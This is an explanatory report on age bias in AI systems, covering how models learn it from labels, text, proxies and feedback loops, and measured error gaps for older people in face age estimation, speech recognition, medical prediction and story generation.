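Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models that choose between two answers and whose internal numbers stay fixed during the further training. Suppose the two groups' internal numbers differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Changing the mix of groups can then change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, the limit is 2 percentage points. The X-ray model had probably learned from some older patients in its earlier training, so the experiment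 does not show that training can leave them out entirely.

### Prejudiced labels

Suppose an employer's records cover 500 younger and 500 older applicants who are equally qualified. The employer hired 100 of the younger applicants (20%) and 65 of the older ones (13%). The older group's hiring rate is 35% lower, the same as the callback gap for the oldest applicants in the largest US experiment.

A model that learns to predict "hired" from these records will give a typical younger applicant a score of 0.20 and an equally qualified older applicant 0.13. Older people make up half of the data, so they are not under-represented. Adding 500 older applicants from the same employer would add about 65 hires, so the model would reproduce the employer's hiring pattern more precisely, but the older applicant's score would still be 0.13.

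How a company uses the scores can widen the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest decision rule, which accepts everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the company would interview all the younger applicants and none of the older ones, even though the original employer hired some of both. In practice, scores also vary with qualifications, so the exclusion would rarely be total.

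Labels can be biased in two ways. Sometimes the label is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants to know, as when "hired" stands in for "would do the job well". Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias. In other cases, which they call historical bias, the data describes the world correctly but the world is unfair, as when older workers' skills are out of date because employers stopped training them. A developer can reduce measurement bias by finding a better label, but the skills gap would still affect that label.

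Baumann describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment prospects. It gave lower scores to older people, women and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. Such scores may correctly predict who will find work, but if older people take longer to find work partly because employers discriminate, denying them support because of their scores adds to the disadvantage.

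Some hiring systems learn from the people a company already employs. *Digital Ageism* (Chu, Nyrup and colleagues, 2022) warns that an algorithm built to imitate past hiring may favour young men because they resemble the current staff. A shortage of older employees can then disadvantage older applicants just as prejudiced labels can, whatever caused the shortage. Suppose ageist advertisements discouraged older people from applying, but the employer hired the same share of applicants from each age group. A model trained on all the applications would learn no age penalty, but a model that looked for people similar to current staff would favour the young.

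### Associations in text

A language model can learn age bias without any hiring records, because it learns which words tend to appear together. Suppose its training text contains 1,000 sentences about older workers and 1,000 about younger workers. If 300 of the sentences about older workers describe them as slow, compared with 50 of those about younger workers, the model will learn that "slow" is six times as likely after a mention of an older worker. This happens even though both groups appear equally often, and adding more text with the same slant would not change the ratio. If a company uses the model to assess applicants, this association could lower an older applicant's score.

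Researchers can measure such associations because language models represent words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test takes a word's average similarity to one set of words and subtracts its average similarity to another set. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) applies this test to messages that AI models wrote for different age groups, checking whether the words are closer to terms for energy or to terms for experience, and whether they are closer to terms for innovation or to terms for tradition.

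Even complimentary text can teach a model a stereotype. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a story written by a language model. The sentence praises Margaret, but "despite" implies that people her age are not usually eager for change. A model trained on many sentences like this one learns that assumption, even though each sentence describes an exception to it.

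Writers also tend to mention what is unusual. A newspaper is more likely to report an 80-year-old's first marathon than an 80-year-old's ordinary day at the office. A collection of text can therefore give a misleading picture of later life even if every sentence in it is true.

### Proxies for age

Even if the age field is deleted from a dataset, other fields can reveal a person's age. An applicant who finished high school in 1981, for example, was probably about 63 in 2026. If an employer hired few older applicants, a model trained on its records will learn to associate early graduation years with not being hired. *AI ageism* (Stypinska, 2022) gives the date of a candidate's first job as another possible source of this bias. Hiring platforms can also use these dates to exclude older people without a model. According to Chu and colleagues, platforms including Jobr came under investigation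 in 2017 because applicants could not select a graduation year or first-job date before 1980.

Several weak clues together can reveal age almost as well as a date. Suppose a fifth of applicants are over 55, and a résumé contains three clues, such as an old-fashioned first name, that are each three times as common among them as among younger applicants. If the clues are independent, the odds that this applicant is over 55 rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. A model can therefore put older applicants at a disadvantage without working out anyone's age, just by learning that each clue goes with rejection.

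Researchers have begun to test what language models infer from such clues. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models fill in the missing name in sentences that hint at a person's age, such as one about a 45th birthday. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could identify applicants' ethnic background from de-identified résumés without error when the remaining cues were prominent. Age may be easier to identify than ethnicity because most résumés include many dates. Removing every date would also hide how much experience an applicant has, which employers have good reason to ask about.

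A proxy passes on bias from elsewhere, usually the labels or the text. If the labels were fair, the graduation year would do much less harm. Information about age can even help older people, as in the one-number example, where the model can't get both groups right without it. A speech recogniser that can detect an older voice may transcribe it better. Deleting age therefore makes more sense for a hiring model trained on past decisions than for a speech recogniser trained on accurate transcripts.

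### Choosing the likeliest output

A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. If 60% of the characters in its training stories are young, a model that always picks the most likely age will make every character young.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. The model raises each option's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. The table applies this to a simplified model that chooses a character's age group in one step.

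| Character | Share in the data (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 81% | 100% |
| Middle-aged | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Older | 15% | 5% | 0% |

A model can underrepresent older people even when its training data includes them in proportion to their share of the population. For example, if 15% of the population and 15% of the characters in the data are older, older characters can still become rare or vanish in the model's output. If the model always picks the most likely option, adding more older characters to the data changes nothing until they outnumber the young ones.

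Sojib and colleagues found a narrow range of ages among the main characters when they asked three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B) for 500-word stories about everyday subjects such as online banking. In the 198 stories where the request mentioned only "a person", the main character's median age was 30. Only 6% of these characters were between 40 and 59. Another 15 were 60 or over, all in Gemini's stories. Most of the stories did not give an age, so another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated it from details such as career stage.

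The models may produce these ages because young characters are common in the training data, because the models favour likely outputs, or both. The names are clearer evidence of narrowing. When the request specified an older adult, Gemini called the main character Arthur in 64 of 66 stories. It is very unlikely that 97% of older characters in its training data have that name.

### The proposed feedback loop

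Poor service could also reduce older people's share of future data. If a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding older users, some of them will stop using it. The company will then collect fewer recordings of older voices, and the next version may work even worse for them.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' mathematical model of this process, the size of each group in the next round is the number of users who stay plus the number who join, and users are less likely to stay if the system makes more errors for them.

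The one-number example shows how quickly the loop could work. Suppose an app starts with 15 older and 85 younger users, and the same numbers join in every round. Each group loses a share of its users equal to its error, so an error of 0.72 means 72% of them leave. After three rounds of retraining, older people's share of users has fallen from 15% to 5%, and their error has risen from 0.72 to 0.90. But the average error across all users has fallen from 0.13 to 0.05, because so few of the remaining users are older. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also makes the point that overall accuracy can improve while a badly served group shrinks.

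Fairness rules may not stop the loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows mathematically that a disadvantaged group can still shrink if the rule equalises something other than what makes people stay. For example, a company might equalise error rates while older users leave because the text is too small.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) explains that feedback can also affect what the data records about people. For example, a 58-year-old job seeker might get a low score, lose access to a training course because of it, and stay unemployed. The outcome seems to confirm the score and becomes a label for the next model. This loop can occur even if the number of older people in the data doesn't fall.

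Chu and colleagues propose a broader cycle that starts with stereotypes. Designers who assume that older people are ill or bad with technology leave them out of research and mostly build health products for them. The data from those products then mainly describes older people with health problems, which encourages companies to build more health products.

The evidence for a feedback loop involving age is limited. Chu and colleagues' cycle is a conceptual model. Stypinska writes that the links between the different forms of AI ageism still need systematic testing, and Seifert calls for empirical research on whether narrow portrayals of older people reinforce stereotypes. Amundsen says confirming the causal steps in her model would require controlled studies.

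Hashimoto and colleagues partly tested the loop, but for dialect rather than age. They had 1,000 online workers copy out tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of the two. The workers then said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers because running them with real users would have cost too much. In the simulation, giving extra weight to large errors raised the share of African-American English users who stayed from 70% to 85%. However, the workers were copying assigned tweets, and the study recorded whether they said they would leave, not whether they actually left.

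The loop could also be weaker for age than for dialect because people keep ageing into the older group. Someone who uses a voice assistant every day at 60 may still be using it at 70. Companies can break the loop by paying older people for recordings instead of relying on whoever uses the product.

### How later tuning changes what a model has learned

Tuning a language model on people's ratings of its replies can weaken or even reverse a bias against older people that it learned from text, if the raters mark down ageist replies.

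Suppose that, before tuning, a model favours the younger of two equally qualified workers in 60% of its replies and the older one in 40%. If tuning makes replies favouring the younger worker 20% less likely relative to the others, the ratio becomes 48 to 40, and the model still favours the younger worker 55% of the time. If tuning instead makes those replies 90% less likely, with the same training text, the ratio becomes 6 to 40, and the model favours the older worker 87% of the time.

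Some current models lean towards older workers when asked directly. *BiasLab* (2026) gave ten models the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and the reverse claim. All ten rejected the claim favouring younger workers. They supported the reverse claim less strongly than they rejected the first, but overall nine of the ten leaned towards older workers. Tuning is a plausible explanation, since raters may object more to remarks against older workers than to those against younger ones. But the study did not compare the same models before and after tuning, so it cannot show that tuning was the cause.

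Tuning also depends on what raters notice. They can easily spot a reply that describes older people as a burden, but may give a high rating to one that kindly offers to make an older person's decision for them. This may help explain a result that Sojib and colleagues cite, in which language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did but about as much benevolent ageism. Raters may also share the stereotypes, and few of the raters in OpenAI's early survey were over 35.

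A model that answers direct questions fairly may still be biased when it makes a decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models passed explicit tests of bias but still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. It also cites a hiring study in which the bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, the opposite of what many people would expect.

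A conventional hiring model trained on past decisions usually has no such tuning stage, so its developers would have to correct the labels or adjust the scores.

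## Do AI systems make more errors on older people, and does more data help?

AI systems often make more errors on older people, but the gap varies greatly between systems, and some tests show no gap or fewer errors on older people. Training on older voices has cut some speech recognisers' errors by more than half. More data may help less in medicine, where older patients are often well represented but their cases seem to be harder.

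### Guessing ages from faces

Software that estimates people's ages from photographs tends to guess too low for older people. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, gave ten AI models and 30 students the same 240 photographs of white adults, 80 in each of three age groups. The table shows results in years for four of the models and the average of all ten. A negative bias means the guesses were too low.

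| Model | Average error, ages 20–39 | Average error, ages 60–79 | Average bias, ages 20–39 | Average bias, ages 60–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO v2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | +1.7 | −1.4 |
| DEX | 2.7 | 7.7 | −0.9 | −7.6 |
| FaceAge | 7.3 | 5.8 | +6.4 | +1.3 |
| DeepFace | 4.9 | 21.0 | +4.4 | −21.0 |
| All ten models | 3.9 | 7.7 | +2.1 | −5.7 |

The students also underestimated the oldest group, but by less. Without DeepFace, the models' average underestimate would fall from 5.7 years to 4.0.

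Overall, the researchers found smaller errors for the models than for the students, who did better only on people in their seventies. However, they used an unusual measure of error, the distance between each guess and the average guess for the same face, with separate averages for models and students. If all ten models guessed 50 for a woman of 70, their error would be zero. Ganel and colleagues chose this measure to separate inconsistent guesses from consistently wrong ones. The result shows that the models mostly agreed with one another more than the students did, but not necessarily that they were more accurate.

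FaceAge was the only model with a smaller average error for the oldest group than for the youngest. Its developers had trained it mostly on people aged 60 and over, so the mix of ages in the training data probably matters. But MiVOLO v2 was more accurate than FaceAge on older faces without being trained mostly on older people. Ganel and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to their designs, since their training data overlapped considerably.

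### How a small average can hide a consistent error

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out when an age-estimation program's bias is averaged over everyone. Suppose a program guesses that every 20-year-old is 24 and every 70-year-old is 66. If the two groups are the same size, its average bias is zero, even though every guess is off by four years.

This pattern appears when a photograph leaves some doubt about a person's age. A model can then reduce its average error by moving its guess towards the average age in its training data. In simplified form:

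guess = w × (age the photograph suggests) + (1 − w) × (average age in the training data)

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model gets more information from the photograph. In the one-number model of scarce data, w is 0. If w is 0.9 and the average training age is 35, the model guesses 66.5 for a face that suggests 70 and 21.5 for one that suggests 20. Raising the average training age to 65 changes these guesses to 69.5 and 24.5, which reduces the error for the older face but increases it for the younger one. FaceAge's errors look similar, with a small bias for older people and a large one for younger people. Raising w would reduce the error for both groups.

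A consistent error matters most when a decision depends on a cutoff. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, tested software designed to flag suspicious ages in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. On 283,515 photographs, the average error was 2.94 years. The average bias was −0.33 years overall, but −2.2 years for people aged 60 and over.

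Some Indian pensions start at 60. With an exact cutoff at that age, the software would classify 21.4% of people aged 60 and over as too young, but only 2.6% of younger people as old enough. With a cutoff at 18, it would classify 2.4% of adults as under 18. The error rate for people aged 60 and over is higher partly because nobody in the data is over 75, so a large share of that group is close to the cutoff.

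Athar and colleagues suggest checking documents in borderline cases. If the software makes no decision on estimates within six years of 60, it wrongly classifies 3.6% of people aged 60 and over as too young. They also propose that staff review every case the software flags, so nobody would lose a benefit because of the estimate alone. The researchers had to treat the age on each person's record as correct, although the software is meant to find false records.

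Scarce data is unlikely to explain the whole gap in age estimation. According to Athar and colleagues, datasets tend to have few images of both children under five and people over 70. But their model's average error was 0.75 years for the youngest children and about 4 years for people over 45. Adults' faces change more slowly than small children's, and people of the same age look increasingly different as they get older. More photographs of people over 75 could still help, because a model trained without examples above that age will tend to guess too low for people near it.

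### Reading expressions

Software that reads facial expressions also makes more errors on older people. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested five such models and found that all of them were less accurate on older adults than on young ones, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. (Matching a face to an identity, as when someone unlocks a phone, is a different task, so these figures do not carry over to it.)

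The gap depended heavily on the expression. The models recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age, but two of them, trained on the AffectNet dataset, recognised 90.5% and 94.8% of neutral expressions in young adults and only 29.8% and 32.5% in older adults. Wrinkles and folds may resemble parts of an expression. In a care home, software with this fault could report that a resident sitting quietly is sad or angry.

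For the three models trained on another dataset, RAF-DB, confidence scores also became less reliable as the age of the faces increased. A developer who sent only low-confidence cases to a person for review would therefore miss more of the errors on older people.

Adjusting how models are trained can reduce the gap. *Bridging the gap in FER* tested three changes, including a loss that weights errors by age. Recognition of older people's expressions improved consistently, particularly for the expressions that had caused the most errors. The age labels were estimates, so developers may not need exact ages to make this kind of correction. The improvement also suggests that older faces are not inherently unreadable, even if they are harder to read for a model trained mostly on younger ones.

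### Recognising speech

The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead.

Age can make a voice quieter, hoarser, shakier and slower (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Back to Basics*). But speech recognisers sometimes transcribe middle-aged speakers more accurately than young adults. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*) tested nine recognisers on English recordings from Common Voice, and all nine made fewer errors on speakers in their fifties than on speakers in their twenties. Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, had an error rate of 9.7% for speakers in their fifties and 13.4% for those in their twenties.

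On a second dataset, Fair-Speech, the result depended on the system. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 11.4% for people aged 46 to 65 and 5.0% for those aged 18 to 22. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rates were 2.8% and 3.5%. Both systems transcribed the same recordings, so the older voices were not harder for every system.

Age may not be the cause of either result. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 9.4% for white speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a rate of 2.8% for both. If the oldest group contained more white speakers, Whisper would make more errors on that group regardless of age. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also reports that people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate of any age group in Fair-Speech, probably because the groups were badly balanced.

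*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) also found that speech recognition generally made fewer errors on older groups than on the youngest. But its age groups covered different ages in different sets of recordings, and the researchers advise against treating the result as an effect of age.

These results don't show how error rates change after 65, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) found almost no age gap for people reading Dutch aloud. Whisper large-v3 made errors on 4% of words in 200 recordings of people aged 60 and over, about the same as its published rate for Dutch speakers of all ages.

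By contrast, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that their speech recogniser made more errors on older Dutch speakers than on teenagers from the same collection. The recogniser was trained only on adults aged 18 to 65. When both groups read aloud, it made errors on 27.7% of the words spoken by the 68 people aged 65 and over, and 21.5% of the teenagers' words. The error rate for children was higher still, at 41.6%.

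Tay and colleagues found a far larger difference between languages. Seven systems had error rates of 0.2% to 2.9% on English speakers aged 50 and over, but 18.6% to 52.6% on older Chinese speakers. This is not a fair comparison of languages, because the Chinese recordings came from SeniorTalk, whose speakers are 75 to 85 and talk spontaneously. Age is not the only difficulty, since most of the systems also did badly on regional Chinese accents. Human transcribers had an error rate of only 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, so most of the speech was intelligible.

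### Is it age or illness?

Some speech recognition errors that seem to come from age may come from illness. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) studied 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. They transcribed the recordings with two smaller versions of Whisper. After adjusting for age and other differences, they found that the error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. Neither mild cognitive impairment nor age made a detectable difference.

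Loudness, voice quality and pauses predicted transcription errors, which fits the idea that changed voices are harder to transcribe. But the larger of the two Whisper models had a smaller gap in errors between speakers with and without dementia, so a better model can overcome some of the difficulty.

*WildElder* found that a speech recogniser's error rates for Mandarin speakers were fairly stable from age 70 to 85, rose markedly after that and were highest between 90 and 95, even though the recogniser had already had extra training on older people's speech. But most speakers in the dataset are between 70 and 85, so the increase could reflect a shortage of very old speakers as well as greater changes in their voices.

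### Training speech recognisers on older voices

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on less than ten hours of speech from Dutch people aged 65 and over. *EchoVoices* (2025) used SeniorTalk for fine-tuning.

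Recordings of older people are scarce, so Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic ones in *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*. A language model rewrote existing transcripts as sentences that older people might say, and a speech generator read them in voices modelled on real older speakers. Adding these recordings to the training data roughly halved the speech recognition errors, as the table shows.

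| Experiment | People in the test | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekoufandeh and colleagues | Dutch, 65 and over | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| *EchoVoices* (characters) | Mandarin, 75–85 | 56.3% | 17.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | English, 70 and over | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean, 75 and over | 11.6% | 4.8% |

When Shekoufandeh and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper only on older speakers, it also made fewer errors on other groups. Its error rate fell from 26.1% to 23.1% on Dutch children and from 42.1% to 28.2% on non-native adults. Training on all the groups together gave error rates of 10.0% for older people and 5.0% for native children. Both rates were far lower than before any fine-tuning, but the gap between them grew from 2.6 to 5.0 percentage points. The study did not include native adults under 65, so it cannot show whether older people caught up with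 them.

Synthetic data can add stereotypes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the language model sometimes began sentences with "Back in my day" and tended to replace "child" with "grandchildren". A recogniser trained on such sentences may improve more at transcribing talk about grandchildren than at transcribing a call to the bank. The English test also had only 299 recordings.

The improvement may not carry over to new recordings. Van Dijk and colleagues took a version of Whisper that Shekoufandeh's team had fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers and tested it on conversations between ten people aged 65 and over and a health chatbot. The fine-tuned model made errors on 14% of words, compared with 10% for the general model it started from and 6% for a newer general model, Whisper large-v3. It also did worse than both general models on the Common Voice recordings of older people.

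One likely explanation is that fine-tuning fitted the model to the features of one collection, such as its short sentences and recording conditions, as well as to the sound of older voices. The test used only about 11 minutes of conversation. The researchers produced the correct transcripts by editing Whisper large-v3's output, which may have favoured that model.

General models can still fail badly on individual replies. In one conversation, a participant said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), and an older version of Whisper transcribed it as a sentence thanking viewers for watching, which it had probably learned from video captions. An average error rate reveals little about such mistakes, but they could matter a great deal if a clinic relied on the transcript.

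More varied data from younger adults also helped older speakers, but it did not reliably close the gap. Patel and colleagues added copies of their adult recordings with the speed changed and parts of the sound distorted. When people spoke to a machine, errors fell from 40.9% to 37.2% for older speakers and from 38.6% to 26.4% for teenagers, so the gap grew from 2.3 to 10.8 points. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a small Whisper model on ordinary adult speech narrowed the corresponding gap from 10.3 to about 6 points.

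Adjusting a model to each speaker as it transcribes has produced much smaller gains. In *MOPSA* (2025), Deng, Xie and colleagues reduced error rates by 0.86 percentage points for older English speakers and 1.47 for older Cantonese speakers. *Decoding while Adapting* (2026) reports reductions of 0.61 and 1.22 points. The starting rates were about 20% for English and 27% for Cantonese, so most of the errors remained.

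### Medical predictions

In medicine, predictions can be less accurate for older patients even when the data includes many of them. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 30 days. A standard measure for such models is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

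The model scored 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 and over, meaning it put about 5% of such pairs in the wrong order for the younger group and about 15% for the older one. The test included 1,968 younger patients and 1,840 older ones. If the training data had a similar mix, a shortage of older patients is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

A more plausible cause is that older patients often have several illnesses at once, so those who die and those who survive are harder to tell apart. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* gives this explanation for why its intensive care model was less accurate for patients aged 65 and over.

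Results from a model that predicts restricted blood flow to the heart give some support to this explanation. In *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models*, the model's AUROC was nearly the same for patients under 50 (0.941) and those over 70 (0.938). It fell more between patients with few other conditions (0.951) and those with many (0.934). These differences are small, but they suggest that a patient's other illnesses can matter more than age.

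Medical images of older people may be harder to interpret too. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine models that scored lung damage on chest X-rays. Eight agreed less well with the reference scores in at least one of two older groups (75 to 84 and 85 and over) than in patients aged 50 to 64. Frail patients can be hard to position for an X-ray, so poorer images might contribute to the gap. The ninth model, which won the competition, had no detectable gap on the same images, so a better model may be able to overcome much of the difficulty. However, some age groups were small, so the test could have missed a modest gap.

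A system can also work well where older people are the majority. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* tested models that predict falls, including at a geriatric hospital where most patients were in their eighties. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between age groups, but some groups' results fell outside the range they had set for fairness, which was 0.8 to 1.25 times the largest group's result.

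Giving a medical model more information about age can help when the signs of disease change as people get older. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* describes a model that adjusts how it reads heart tracings to the patient's age and sex. It was measured by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most abnormalities and raises few false alarms. For women over 75, the score rose from 0.850 in the previous version to 0.868. Other groups also improved, including younger patients, but women over 75 still had the lowest score, compared with 0.911 for young men.

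## Do AI models repeat the age stereotypes found online?

AI models repeat several age stereotypes that are common online, although recent models usually express them in kind language. They mostly write about people around 30 when a request doesn't mention age, and they often show older characters receiving help from younger ones. The largest study of the online material looked at age and gender together and found that pictures and text online make women seem younger than men.

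### Women look younger than men online

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Their main collection came from Google Images searches for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender and age bracket of each face.

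Women looked younger than men in every source. In the Google searches, the average gap was about a third of an age bracket. The adult brackets are between 7 and 20 years wide, so this gap does not convert neatly into years, but other collections give it in years.

| Images | How the researchers knew people's ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb | Date of birth and date of photograph | 6.5 years |
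| Celebrities in Google Images | Date of birth and date of photograph | 5.4 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Date of birth and date of photograph | 3.3 years |
| UTKFace, a face dataset from the web | Mostly software estimates | 5.1 years |

The celebrity figures are the most reliable, because they do not depend on anyone guessing an age from a face. They also have the most obvious explanation, which is that the entertainment industry favours young women.

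According to the US census data that Guilbeault and colleagues used, working men and women have had similar ages since at least 2009, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet men looked older in the Google images.

This comparison covers only five broad industries, because the researchers could not get census data on age and gender together for individual occupations. Some of the pictures may therefore be accurate. If many women became surgeons only recently, for example, female surgeons will be younger on average than male surgeons, even if women and men across the industry are the same age on average.

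Men were more likely to look older than women in pictures of high-status and well-paid occupations. The correlations were very weak, at 0.08 for status and 0.11 for earnings, so status and earnings each account for about 1% of the variation between occupations.

The study suggests that a model trained on online images will have fewer examples of older women than of older men to learn from. CelebV-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces from YouTube videos, has a similar skew, with 33% of the women labelled young compared with 20% of the men. The study measured the difference between women and men, so it does not show that older people in general are missing from online images or are portrayed negatively.

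### The same pattern in language models

Guilbeault and colleagues then looked for a link between gender and age in GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model represents words and sentences as lists of numbers. The researchers wrote 50 sentences about males, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching sentences about females. For each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", they measured whether the category's numbers were closer to those of the male or the female sentences. They did the same with 50 pairs of sentences about young and old people.

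The more the model associated a category with men, the more it associated that category with older people. The correlation was 0.87, so a category's position on the gender scale accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in its position on the age scale. The researchers found similar patterns in eight other models, including the much newer GPT-4.

This correlation is far stronger than anything in the images, but it compares social roles, not individual men and women. A chairman is typically both male and senior in the texts that models learn from, so a long list of such roles could produce a high correlation even if the model assigned the same age to a man and a woman in the same job. In a separate test, however, ChatGPT gave slightly lower ages to invented job applicants with women's names than to those with men's names, even for the same occupation.

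The age scale also partly compares adults with children, so it does not isolate old age. For the simpler models, the researchers defined "older" with the words "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "younger" with "child", "teenager" and "adolescent". "Senior" can also describe a job title. Adding words such as "elderly" and "retired" did not change the result, but the longer list still included "adult" and "parent". The finding is therefore better evidence that models associate women with youth than that they associate any particular traits with people over 65.

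The similarity between the images and the models does not prove that one caused the other. The Science News headline *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* goes further than the evidence, because GPT-2 learned from text, not from the images. The images and the models could both reflect a third cause, such as decades of films and news reports about older men in charge.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on ordinary text and once on text edited so that women and men have the same ages. If the link between gender and age disappeared from the second model, the text would be the cause. Guilbeault and colleagues did not run such a test, and they call for research on the causes. One possible cause they raise is that men contribute more of the material on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. They suggest that training data from a more equal mix of contributors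 might help, but it might not, because women can hold the same stereotypes as men.

### Do image searches change people's beliefs?

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether stereotyped pictures affect the people who look at them. They randomly assigned American adults to two groups, and 459 people completed the task. One group searched Google Images for occupations. For each one, they uploaded a picture, labelled the gender of the person in it and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, then estimated the average age of people in each job and chose which gender was more common in it.

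People in the control group already thought that workers in female-dominated jobs were 2.15 years younger. Among people who had searched for pictures of workers, the gap between jobs illustrated with a woman and jobs illustrated with a man was 0.84 years wider, or about three years. So most of the gap existed before the search, which seems to have widened it.

Even the 0.84 years may not be entirely due to the pictures. The researchers randomly chose who searched for occupations, but the participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thinks of librarians as young women may pick a picture that fits that belief. The experiment also measured beliefs only right after each search, so it does not show whether the effect lasts.

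The evidence about hiring is weaker. Participants in the control group recommended hiring older people for jobs they associated with men and younger people for jobs they associated with women, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. Those participants had not searched for pictures of workers, so the search could not have caused this preference.

### What age do models choose when nobody asks for one?

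A model's default age is the age it states or implies for a story's main character when the request does not mention age. Sojib and colleagues measured it in stories from Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama on 22 everyday topics, such as making friends and debt repayment. Each request asked for a story "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". The researchers sent every request to every model three times, which produced 594 stories, a third of them from requests that did not mention age.

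Their first measure compares each of these neutral stories with the stories that the same model wrote about younger and older adults on the same topic. Another model converts every story into a list of numbers. The default-age lean is then:

lean = cos(n, y) − cos(n, o)

Here n is the neutral story, y is the average of the three younger-adult stories and o is the average of the three older-adult ones. The function cos (cosine similarity) is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. If a neutral story has a similarity of 0.80 to the younger-adult stories and 0.75 to the older-adult ones, its lean is +0.05. A positive lean means the story reads more like one about a younger adult.

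On average, the stories leaned towards younger adults (+0.043). They did so for 21 of the 22 topics, most strongly for social media, career growth and personal finances. Only stories about current politics leaned towards older adults. All three models' stories leaned young on average, Llama's the most (+0.060) and Gemini's the least (+0.029).

The direction of the lean is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because a story could resemble the younger-adult stories for reasons other than the character's age. If a model fills its older-adult stories with widowhood and retirement, almost any ordinary story, including one about a 50-year-old, will look closer to the younger-adult stories.

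The second measure avoids this problem by using the characters' ages:

default position = (neutral age − younger age) / (older age − younger age)

Each age is the median for that kind of story. Suppose the main characters have a median age of 23 in younger-adult stories, 33 in neutral ones and 73 in older-adult ones. The default position is (33 − 23) ÷ (73 − 23), or 0.2, so the neutral characters are a fifth of the way from the younger group to the older one.

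The default position averaged 0.23 and was below 0.5 for every topic. Across all the stories, the median ages were 23, 30 and 72. These medians would give a position of 0.14, but the researchers calculated a value for each model and topic before averaging.

When the request didn't mention age, the characters' median age ranged from 26 in stories about employment, career growth and future savings to 38 in stories about new technology. Only 6% of these characters were middle-aged. The share was even lower when the request mentioned age, because the models treated "younger" as meaning starting out and "older" as meaning retired. The stories therefore hardly ever include people such as a 52-year-old seeking promotion, who might well face ageism at work.

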